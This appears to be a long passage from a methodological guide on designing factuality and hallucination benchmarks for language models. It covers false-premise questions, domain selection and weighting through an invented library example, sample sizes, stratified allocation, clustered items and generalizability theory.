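False premises are a different kind of difficulty, because a model can know a fact and still accept a question that contradicts it. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first asked a question with a true premise, such as whether John Lennon died in New York City. If the model said yes, they asked both whether he died in Liverpool and where in Liverpool he died. On art questions that used a closely related false detail, eight models rejected the false detail 66% of the time in the yes-or-no version but only 48% in the open version.

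The models' ability to reject false premises also seemed to vary by subject, but not in line with their accuracy on true ones. Of the three domains tested (art, people and places), they were most accurate on true premises about people but best at rejecting false premises about places.

Three domains are too few for a general rule, and some models tended to say "yes" or "no" whatever the question. If models leaned towards "yes" on questions about people, they would seem both to know that domain well and to be easily misled in it. The models are also old, but Alansari and Luqman found that false premises still led to hallucinations in all 17 models they tested, including GPT-5. For example, they asked when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule.

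The form of the question can also change which model looks better. In the Arabic test, Qwen3-235B and Jais, an Arabic model, had hallucination rates of 77% and 76% on questions about Arab culture. On deliberately misleading questions, Qwen3-235B's rate was 54% and Jais's was 91%. A test with only straightforward cultural questions might have shown no difference between them.

### Testing without filling every cell

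A test that covers ten subjects, three languages and three types of question has 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 combinations. Adding three countries and two periods brings the total to 540. Each combination needs enough questions to give a usable error rate, so most evaluators cannot cover them all.

A test doesn't need to cover every combination of subject and country. If country matters in only four of the ten subjects, a designer can use three countries for those four and ignore country in the other six. That makes 4 × 3 + 6 = 18 combinations instead of 30.

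A designer can also start from a baseline and change one thing at a time. The baseline is ordinary questions in English on all ten subjects, which takes ten cells. Repeating those questions in two other languages takes 20 more, and asking two other types of question in English takes another 20, for a total of 50. The designer can then predict the error rates in the empty cells by adding the effects. For example, if the error rate in law is 20% at baseline, 10 points higher in Portuguese and 15 points higher with false premises, the prediction for false premises in Portuguese is 45%.

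This prediction fails if language and question type interact, as they appear to in the Indian-language results. The designer can check by testing a few of the missing cells. If the actual rate for false premises in Portuguese is 57%, the interaction is 12 points, and the other cells that combine Portuguese with false premises need their own questions.

Almeida and colleagues used a similar design, with 23 regions (22 countries and a "world" category) and 13 languages. They filled only 39 of the 299 possible combinations, covering every region in English and 16 countries in a local language as well. This is enough to compare countries in English, and to compare English with a local language for those 16 countries. It doesn't measure how well a model answers questions about Indonesia in Portuguese, but few people are likely to ask such questions.

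A more economical design, which statisticians call a Latin square, gives each subject every language once and every type of question once:

| Subjects | English | Portuguese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Names | Dates and numbers | False premises |
| 5 to 7 | Dates and numbers | False premises | Names |
| 8 to 10 | False premises | Names | Dates and numbers |

This takes only 30 cells, and the averages for the ten subjects are comparable as long as the effects don't interact. If false premises lower scores by an extra 12 points in Hindi, subjects 1 to 4 will each look four points worse than they should, because that combination is one of their three cells. The design is therefore useful for balancing out divisions but poor for finding interactions.

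The easiest option is to let the questions vary and label each one, but labels can overlap. In the Arabic test, 14 of the 17 models did worse on historical questions than on the test as a whole. But about 63% of the historical questions also concern Arab culture, compared with 37% of all the questions, so the models may have struggled with culture rather than history.

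## Which domains should go in, and how much should each count?

Every field that a designer adds to a test brings its own languages, places, dates and question types to cover, so most tests have to leave some fields out. The designer then has to decide how much each remaining field counts. Outsiders can check both choices if the designer follows these steps and publishes the results:

1. State the decision that the score will inform.
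2. List candidate fields from an existing classification.
3. For each field, record how often people ask about it and how much harm a wrong answer could do.
4. Write a rule for which fields go in.
5. Give each included field a weight.
6. Ask experts what is missing.

As an example, take an invented city library that wants to put a chatbot on its public computers and has to choose a model.

### The decision and the list of fields

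The library wants the model that is least likely to misinform its visitors, so it needs a single score that reflects what visitors ask and which errors could hurt them. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix may not need an overall score.

Starting from an existing classification is better than listing domains from scratch, because fields that would otherwise be overlooked appear as empty rows. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. They found that the benchmarks centre on programming, while most jobs and economic value are in other fields. *ORQA* (2026), a framework for testing professional knowledge by occupation, notes that a model with a high score on an abstract test might still be little help to a mechanic, a groundskeeper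 or a nurse.

A list of occupations suits a test of knowledge used at work. Library visitors often ask questions for personal reasons, so the library would do better with a list of subjects, such as the one it uses to shelve its books. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses a list of 30 subjects for chatbot conversations, including "law and politics" and "entertainment".

It also helps to classify each question by both a broad topic and a narrower subject. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating language models with a community of users, does this for each conversation because broad topics can hide niche requests. At the library, the label "law" could hide that nearly all the legal questions are about rent and benefits.

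### What people ask chatbots

AI companies publish a lot of data on use, but most of it doesn't sort conversations by subject. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 29% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, 24% were requests for information and 24% were about writing. Those three categories still lead in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which puts images and other media at 7.8% of messages. Because these categories are types of task, an evaluator can't use them to work out a weight for health. A question about a child's fever, for example, could count as guidance or as information.

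Even when a company reports on a subject, the figure depends on what it counted. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care, a category that includes insurance and medical bills. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations asked for personal guidance. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness, or about 1.6% of all conversations. But Anthropic left out questions that only sought objective information, which matter most for a factuality test.

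A domain's share of all messages can't serve directly as its weight, because many messages contain no factual question. If 5% of messages are factual questions about health and 40% are factual questions of any kind, health should get a weight of 5/40, or 12.5%.

The timing of a sample also affects how much each domain appears to count. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June Economic Index that tax requests surged just before the US filing deadline on 15 April, and that recipe requests peak at around 6 p.m. A one-week sample from early April would give tax far too much weight for the rest of the year. Use also changes as people get used to a chatbot. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants came to use the chatbot more for sensitive topics, such as physical and mental health.

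Every source also leaves some users out. OpenAI's regular figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that these figures probably understate business and technical use, because they exclude company accounts and the coding tool Codex.

Researchers without access to company data often use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods they studied, simple factual queries made up 49.2% of Bing Copilot conversations but only 16.6% of WildChat conversations. They conclude that WildChat has too many heavy users and automated prompts to represent typical use. Anthropic (2026) says that WildChat leans more towards casual and creative use than conversations on Claude do. The two descriptions differ, but both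 are good reasons not to base domain weights on WildChat.

The library can avoid most of these problems by running a trial and sorting its own visitors' questions. Suppose the trial produces 1,600 factual questions.

### How much harm a wrong answer could do

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the stakes of 249,834 Claude conversations. The ratings reflected how hard the outcome would be to undo, how many people would see it and how much damage a mistake would do. They ranged across four tiers, from 0 (private and easily undone) to 3 (irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact).

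| Type of request | Average tier |
|---|---|
| Legal and financial guidance | 2.14 |
| Business | 1.75 |
| Career | 1.70 |
| Software development | 1.37 |
| AI and data tasks | 1.32 |
| Creative content | 1.25 |
| Personal health and lifestyle | 1.19 |
| Academic coursework | 1.06 |

About 24% of the legal and financial conversations were in the top tier. Surprisingly, health ranks below creative writing. This seems to be because Shao and colleagues designed the scale for work that people hand over to AI. A task that affects only the user tends to get a low rating, and a question that doesn't lead to a document or other product gets no rating. Asking how many painkillers are safe to take affects only the user and produces no document, but a wrong answer could be fatal.

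An evaluator can still use the idea of a written scale. For the library, the scale should measure how badly a wrong answer could hurt the person who asked, whether the damage could be undone, and whether the person is likely to check the answer with someone else. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care and immigration, and some said they used AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

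The harm an error does also varies a great deal within a field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a false instruction about treatment or about when a drug is unsafe can be much more dangerous than other medical errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that models with the same accuracy can differ about tenfold in how often they make catastrophic errors.

Choosing a high-risk field doesn't ensure that wrong answers to the questions would do harm. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) covers health, finance and law, citing the European Union's AI Act on where AI can seriously affect people's health, safety and rights. But its basic finance questions are about textbook topics such as inflation and market efficiency. A mistake about market efficiency is unlikely to cost anyone their savings the way a mistake about the penalty for a missed loan payment might.

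### A rule for what goes in

The library counts a field toward the overall score if it accounts for at least 5% of visitors' questions. It also gives a field a separate test, however few questions visitors ask about it, if one wrong answer could kill or permanently injure someone within hours.

| Field | Questions in the trial | Share | Likely result of a bad error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
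| Software | 700 | 43.8% | Lost time or files | Include |
| Health | 300 | 18.8% | Late or wrong treatment | Include |
| History | 300 | 18.8% | A mistake in homework | Include |
| Law | 200 | 12.5% | A missed deadline, even a lost home | Include |
| Sport | 54 | 3.4% | A lost argument | Leave out |
| Gardening | 42 | 2.6% | A dead plant | Leave out |
| Poisoning and other emergencies | 4 | 0.3% | Death | Separate test |

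The four included fields cover 94% of the questions, and the library should publish that figure with the score. It should also write the rule before testing any model. Otherwise, someone who prefers one model could find a reason to drop a field where that model does badly.

A percentage threshold only works if the library first decides how finely to divide the domains. If it had listed housing law (70 questions), family law (70) and employment law (60) separately, each would have fallen below 5% and the test would have contained no law questions.

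### Four ways to set the weights

Once each field has a weight, the overall error rate is

- **weighted error rate** = Σ (weight × error rate in the field)

with weights that add up to 1. The four common ways of setting them suit different purposes.

| Weight by | Best case for it | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The score estimates how often users will get a wrong answer | Rare fields almost disappear |
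| Harm | Costly mistakes count for more | The ratings depend on who makes them |
| Economic value | Official statistics cover the whole economy | Questions outside paid work count for nothing |
| Equal shares | It requires no data | The score depends on how the designer divides the fields |

An evaluator can combine use and harm by multiplying them:

- **weight** = (use × harm) / Σ (use × harm)

The library decides that an error in health or law is twice as bad as one in software or history. It therefore counts each health or law question twice, which gives 600 for health, 400 for law, 700 for software and 300 for history. Dividing by the total of 2,000 gives weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.15.

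The factor of two is a judgement, and another library might choose five. Such judgements can be unreliable. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models understand office documents, experts rated the importance of each point in an answer, but nobody had made sure that they all used the ratings in the same way. According to the report, when the leading model appears to change between industries, the raters' habits may be part of the reason. The weights changed scores by less than three points for each type of file. The library could have all its raters score the same 20 questions first and discuss any large differences.

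Economic weights make most sense for a test of AI at work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes one such test, GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the top nine sectors of the US economy. For a factuality test, wages are a rough measure even of professional knowledge. A nurse's pay, for example, also covers lifting patients and changing dressings, which involve few questions people would ask a chatbot.

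If every domain counts equally, a designer can triple the influence of health by dividing it into medicine, nutrition and mental health. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a correction for sets of benchmarks that could also work for domains. It measures how similar the entries' descriptions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and gives less weight to entries that closely resemble many others. When an entry is unrelated to the rest, adding a second one with similarity *k* to it raises their combined weight from 1 to 1 + (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*). An identical entry therefore adds nothing, and one with a similarity of 0.5 adds a third.

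Some scoring systems change the weights automatically. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives each work activity in a business area the same weight by default, but within an activity, a benchmark loses weight once models score too high on it for their results to be distinguished. This helps rank models, but it makes the score a poor measure of risk. If most models learned the rules on overdraft fees, questions about those fees would count for less, even though customers would ask them just as often.

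### Rare but dangerous fields

Visitors asked the library's chatbot only four questions about poisoning and other emergencies. Suppose the library added this field to the overall score and counted each question twice, as it does for health. If a model had an error rate of 21.5% on everything else and got every emergency question wrong, its overall error rate would rise only to 21.8%.

A bigger weight doesn't solve the problem. To give emergencies a tenth of the score, the library would have to count each emergency question about 56 times. Even then, good results elsewhere could make up for dangerous ones:

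| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on emergencies (weight 0.10) | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate on everything else (weight 0.90) | 21.5% | 28% |
| Weighted error rate | 24.4% | 25.2% |

Model A has the better score, although it gets half the emergency questions wrong.

The remedy is a minimum standard that a model must meet whatever its average score. For example, the library could reject any model that gives dangerous advice on more than 1% of a separate set of emergency questions, then use the weighted score to choose among the rest. People who work in emergency medicine should write these questions, since four real ones are too few to show what visitors might ask. A bare refusal should also count as a failure, because someone whose child has swallowed bleach needs to be told to call for help. Anthropic plans separate evaluations for high-stakes legal, parenting, health and financial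 questions, though it hasn't said whether a model would have to pass them.

Minimum standards work best when there are few of them. If an acceptable model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time.

### The library's blueprint

The library also has to decide how many common and rare facts to include, because rarity can create a false difference between fields. Suppose that in every field, 50% of visitors' questions are about common facts, 30% are about less common facts, and 20% are about rare facts. Multiplying these shares by the field weights gives a blueprint with 12 strata.

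| Field | Common | Less common | Rare | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| Law | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Software | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.35 |
| History | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.15 |

A pilot test of one model then produces these error rates:

| Field | Common | Less common | Rare | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
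| Law | 15% | 35% | 60% | 30% |
| Software | 4% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| History | 20% | 50% | 75% | 40% |

The overall result is

- **weighted error rate** = 0.30 × 20% + 0.20 × 30% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.15 × 40% = 21.5%

The same pilot results give a different figure under each weighting scheme. The wage shares here are invented.

| Weights | Health | Law | Software | History | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
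| Use | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 20.7% |
| Use and harm | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 21.5% |
| Wages | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 17.5% |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25.0% |

Only the top row estimates the share of visitors' questions in these fields that the model would get wrong. The 21.5% counts some errors twice, so it is only an index for comparing models. The model looks best under wage weights, mainly because they give little weight to history, its worst field.

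The weights don't have to match the number of questions. The library could write 100 questions for each field and still apply its own weights when it calculates the average. If it forgot the weights and reported the overall percentage of wrong answers, it would publish 25%.

In this example, the mix of common and rare facts affects the error rate more than the choice between the library's field weights and equal ones. If the library kept its weights but split the questions in each field equally among common, less common and rare facts, the error rate would rise from 21.5% to 26.6%. A designer who publishes the field weights but not the mix of rarity therefore leaves out the more important information.

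### Gaps that experts can find

Experts often review only what is already on a list. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, used a language model to extract recommended practices from published guides, producing lists of 60 practices for diet, 42 for teaching and 62 for caregiving. Experts verified that the practices were distinct and that a person could break one without breaking another. These checks are useful, but they don't show whether a guide left out something important.

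Later steps can also create gaps. Chen and colleagues removed ten caregiving practices about patients' self-care, partly because they considered them too risky to use for generating scenarios. This may have been sensible, but it removed some of the content where a wrong answer could do the most harm. They report the removals, so readers can see that the final 52 practices don't cover the whole original list.

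The library should therefore show its blueprint to people such as a pharmacist and a housing adviser and ask them what is missing. The pharmacist might notice that no question covers taking two medicines together. The adviser might point out that tenants often don't ask about eviction deadlines because they don't know the deadlines exist, so no record of past questions could reveal this need. Staff should also ask who didn't use the trial, such as people who read little English.

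### When weights change which model wins

In HALLUHARD, the choice of weights can decide which of two models looks better. The last two columns of the table apply different weights to the rates that Fan and colleagues measured with web search:

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Equal weights | Coding 60%, others 13.3% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.6% |
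| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% | 27.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower average than GPT-5.2 when all fields are weighted equally, but a higher one when coding counts for 60%. A software company and a law firm could therefore choose different models based on the same results. The ranking can reverse only if each model leads in at least one field. If Claude had also led in coding, no weights could have put GPT-5.2 ahead.

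The point at which the order changes is easy to calculate. Across law, research and medicine, Claude's average rate is 15.1 points lower. In coding, GPT-5.2's rate is 13.2 points lower. If the other three fields share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when coding has a weight of

- **break-even weight** = 15.1 / (15.1 + 13.2) = 53%

But the reversal in the table depends on the scoring unit as well as the weights, because these averages mix an error rate per response in coding with error rates per claim in the other fields. Suppose each coding response contains five elements that could be wrong, such as function calls, and errors in them are independent. The coding error rates per element would then be about 6.6% for Claude and 3.4% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 would still lead in coding, but by only 3.2 points, and coding would need a weight of about 82% for GPT-5.2 to lead overall.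 At a weight of 60%, Claude would have the lower average, 16.2% against 20.3%.

Tests of AI agents suggest that rank reversals are common in some benchmarks and rare in others. *Dual Exam* (2026) normally counts every item equally. Giving its four domains equal weight instead moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second, while GPT-6 Astra stays first.

In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run an online shop, the top four models stay in the same order under three sets of weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, tripled the weight of each scoring category in turn, and no model moved by more than one place. Within each test, the scores measure aspects of one kind of work, so a model that does well on one probably tends to do well on the others. Rankings may depend more on the weights in a factuality test that covers both law and software.

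The library can check whether the exact weights affect its choice by calculating the models' overall scores under several reasonable sets of weights. If the same model scores highest each time, staff don't need to agree on whether a legal error is twice or five times as bad as a software error. If the top model changes, they should settle that question before they buy.

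## How many domains and how many questions are enough?

The library has weights for its four domains but still has to decide how many questions to write. A few hundred independent law questions would be enough to estimate a model's error rate in law to within five percentage points. They would reveal little about a field the test leaves out, and they wouldn't correct for a judge that grades the model too harshly.

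### The margin of error in one domain

Suppose a model gets a share *p* of all possible law questions wrong, and the library draws *n* of them at random. Each answer counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise, so a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so

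- **margin of error** = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)
- **items needed** = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

At an error rate of 30%, a margin of error of ±5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.05² = 323 questions. A margin of ±3 points requires 896.

| True error rate | Items for ±5 points | Items for ±3 points | Items for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 384 | 3,457 |
| 30% | 323 | 896 | 8,067 |
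| 50% | 384 | 1,067 | 9,604 |

A designer who can't estimate the error rate in advance can use the bottom row, which is the worst case. The size of the domain hardly matters unless the domain is small. For example, 147 of the 270 possible questions about EU VAT rates would be enough for ±5 points at an error rate of 30%, because they make up more than half of the domain.

AA-Omniscience's public set has only about 14 questions per topic. At an error rate of 30%, the margin for one topic is ±24 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 54%. A whole domain has about 100 public questions and a margin of ±9 points, which is why Jackson and colleagues call domain results from the public set unreliable. The original full set had margins of about ±7.5 points for a topic and ±3 for a domain. Measuring all 42 topics to within five points would have taken more than 13,500 questions.

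### Very small samples and very low error rates

With 14 questions, the margin of ±24 points is only a rough guide. If the model gets all 14 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model could still make mistakes on other questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

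They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. When all 14 answers are right, the Wilson interval puts the error rate between 0% and 22%. When four of the 14 are wrong, it gives 12% to 55%, while the usual formula gives 5% to 52%.

Showing that an error rate is low also takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous advice on less than 1% of emergency questions, the library would need 299 questions without a single failure, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of answering them all safely (0.99²⁹⁹). Even a model that fails only 0.1% of the time would have a 74% chance of passing. To pass good models more reliably, the library has to write more questions and allow a few failures.

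### Dividing 1,000 questions between four domains

The overall score combines the domains, so its precision depends on how many questions each one gets. If *W* is a domain's weight, *p* its error rate and *n* its number of items, then

- **variance of the weighted error rate** = Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample among strata (here, domains) so that the variance of the overall estimate is as small as possible. According to *TS-Neyman* (2026), each stratum should get items in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the domain's error rate, so a domain gets more questions if it makes up a large share of the overall score or has an error rate near 50%.

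Here is how the rule, using the pilot error rates, and two simpler methods would divide 1,000 questions among the library's domains. The figures in brackets are the margins of error for each domain alone.

| Domain | Weight | Pilot error rate | Neyman | In proportion to weight | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.30 | 20% | 308 (±4.5) | 300 (±4.5) | 250 (±5.0) |
| Law | 0.20 | 30% | 235 (±5.9) | 200 (±6.4) | 250 (±5.7) |
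| Software | 0.35 | 10% | 269 (±3.6) | 350 (±3.1) | 250 (±3.7) |
| History | 0.15 | 40% | 188 (±7.0) | 150 (±7.8) | 250 (±6.1) |
| Standard error of the overall score | | | 1.23 points | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |

The three methods are almost equally precise overall. Using the same number of questions in each domain is about 0.02 points less precise than the best possible division, but it measures history, the domain with the smallest weight, much better than the other methods do. The library should therefore write 250 questions for each domain and weight the results.

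Asking the same number of questions in each domain makes the overall error rate less precise when the domains' weights are very unequal. If one of four domains had 90% of the weight, and every domain had an error rate of 20%, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points with equal numbers of questions and 1.3 points with numbers proportional to weight.

The library's full blueprint also fixes the mix of common and rare facts. Dividing the 1,000 questions among all 12 strata in proportion to weight lowers the standard error to 1.17 points, and Neyman's rule lowers it to 1.13. Drawing 1,000 questions without strata would give 1.30 points. Stratifying is worthwhile mainly because it ensures that each domain has enough questions.

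Tests on language models have found similarly modest gains. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorted questions into five strata by how uncertain a stand-in model was about the answers. Drawing the same number of questions from each stratum cut the squared error to 90.9% of its level under simple random sampling, and drawing in proportion to stratum size cut it to 91.4%. An approximation to Neyman's rule cut it to about 84%, which makes the typical error about 8% smaller. Those strata grouped questions by expected difficulty, so stratifying by subject would probably help less.

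Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten items per stratum. It adds half a right answer and half a wrong one to each stratum's results, so that ten right answers out of ten give an estimated accuracy of 95.5% instead of 100%. Without this adjustment, a stratum with a perfect pilot would appear to have no variation and get no more questions. A perfect pilot could easily happen in software, where a model with a true error rate of 10% has a 35% chance of getting all ten questions right.

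However, noise in a small pilot can make Neyman's rule less efficient than splitting the questions equally, according to work by Cai and Rafi cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026). With only 0.02 points to gain, the library has no reason to take that risk.

### Choosing between two models

The library wants to know which model is better, so the precision of the difference matters more than the precision of either score. It should give both models the same questions, because a question that is hard for both raises both error rates, and its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

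For right-or-wrong answers, the number of questions needed depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Miller's formula for sample size then becomes approximately

- **items needed** = 7.85 × share of questions on which exactly one model is right / difference²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose two models answer the same questions, each has an error rate of about 20%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. Detecting a three-percentage-point difference in their error rates then takes about 1,740 questions. If each model answered a different set, it would take about 2,790 questions per model.

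Miller's own example needs only 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, but it assumes that scores can take any value between 0 and 1 and don't vary from one attempt to the next. With the library's figures, 1,000 questions would reliably detect an overall difference of about four points. Detecting a five-point difference in law alone would take about 630 questions, far more than the 250 in the library's plan.

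Asking each question several times is an easy way to make a model's score somewhat more precise. In an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller calculates that asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition could not cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test. Repetition doesn't improve precision at all if the model gives the same answer every time.

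### Questions that share a source or a conversation

All these formulas assume independent items. Five questions about one court judgment are not independent, since a model that has learned the judgment well will probably get most of them right. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

- **design effect** = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

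where *m* is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. If the correlation among SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities were 0.5, the design effect would be 60, and the 119 questions would be worth about two.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without accounting for groups, using results from Anthropic's models on three tests. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent questions, calculated from the squared ratio of the two standard errors.

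| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error, compared with ignoring groups | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | About 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | About 710 |
| RACE-H (reading passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | About 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score.

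The same problem affects long answers. In HALLUHARD, the 1,500 claims about law came from only 100 conversations. At an error rate of 33.5%, 1,500 independent claims would have a margin of ±2.4 points. If claims in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 3.8 and the margin ±4.7 points. Narrowing that margin substantially would require more conversations, because more claims from the same ones would help very little.

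A designer should therefore use many sources and take few questions from each. *SimpleQA Verified* allowed only one question per source. Designers of medical exams also spread their questions widely because of "case specificity", which means that solving one case is a poor predictor of solving another. *Script Concordance Tests* nevertheless recommends about three questions per case, such as 60 questions on 20 cases, partly because a new case for every question tires candidates. Language models don't get tired, but finding and checking a source takes an expert's time. If that takes nine times as long as writing one more question, and ρ is 0.3, the most precise test for a given amount of work has about √(9 × 0.7/0.3) = 4.6 questions per source. If a new source takes no longer than a new question, the best number is between one and two.

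Accounting for groups is also harder in a small test. *GYROval* warns that the usual correction gives standard errors that are too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that were too narrow even after the correction. One alternative is a statistical model that estimates how much groups vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the common version assumes the same correlation in every group, which fits poorly if some sources have nearly identical questions and others don't. The library would avoid the problem by using one question from each of 250 sources.

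### Domains as a sample

An evaluator who tests four domains often wants to draw conclusions about knowledge in general. The four domains are then a very small sample of all domains, just as the questions are a sample within each domain.

Suppose a model's performance relative to other models varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of 10 points. It might be 12 points better than average in law and 8 points worse in music. Averaging over four domains drawn at random leaves a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 points. Adding more questions to those four domains can't reduce this error, because it comes from which domains the evaluator drew. With 25 domains, the standard error falls to 10/√25 = 2 points.

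Generalizability theory handles both kinds of sampling at once. It splits the variance of a single answer's score into components, one for each source of variation, and then calculates how much of each remains after averaging. Brennan's rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions the test averages over. Here are some invented components for a factuality test, in squared percentage points:

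| Component | What it means | Variance | Divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Some models are more accurate overall | 64 | – |
| Domains | Some domains are harder for every model | 144 | Number of domains |
| Model × domain | A model is relatively better in some domains | 100 | Number of domains |
| Items | Some items are harder than others in the same domain | 600 | Total number of items |
| Model × item, and chance | A model happens to know one fact and not another | 1,000 | Total number of items |

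A domain that is hard for every model doesn't affect a comparison between models tested on the same questions. For comparisons, only the two components that involve a model's own strengths count as error, and Brennan calls their sum relative error. An estimate of a model's actual error rate is less certain, because an evaluator could also have drawn unusually easy domains or items. Brennan uses the term absolute error for the sum of all the components except the one for models.

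For four domains of 250 items each, the variance of the relative error is 100/4 + 1,000/1,000 = 26, and its square root is 5.1 points. The variance of the absolute error also includes 144/4 and 600/1,000, which bring the total to 62.6 and its square root to 7.9 points.

| Domains | Items per domain | Total items | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
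| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Ten times as many questions in the same four domains barely help, while spreading the original 1,000 over 25 domains cuts both errors by more than half. (These figures are for one model. The difference between two models has a standard error about 1.4 times the relative error.)

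The generalizability coefficient expresses the same result as a number from 0 to 1. It is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error variance. The coefficient is 64/(64 + 26) = 0.71 with four domains and 0.93 with 25. Testers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable score.

### How large the domain component is

The case for using many domains depends on how much models' relative performance varies between them. For the six HALLUHARD configurations without web search in the earlier table of hallucination rates, the model × domain component has a standard deviation of about four points across law, research and medicine, which had similar tasks. Adding coding raises it to about eight, though coding also had a different task and scoring rule. Both figures include some chance variation from the choice of questions. With a standard deviation of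 four points, sampling four domains would leave a standard error of two points, compared with five if the standard deviation were 10.

Results tend to vary more across tests that differ in task as well as subject. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and flattery. The generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so four benchmarks were too few to show whether the combined score was nearly useless or very good.

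Variation between questions can also outweigh variation between domains. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, and differences between categories for only 7.7%. On a test like that, adding questions would reduce the largest source of variance.

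In exams for people, adding scenarios can improve reliability much more than adding judges. In *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview*, 29 medical school applicants each discussed three scenarios in front of two judges. The applicant × scenario component, which measures how much applicants' relative performance changed from one scenario to another, accounted for 51% of the variance, and judges accounted for almost none. The generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, was 0.70. The published components imply that adding judges would have raised it to at most about 0.71, while using six scenarios instead of three would have raised it to about 0.82.

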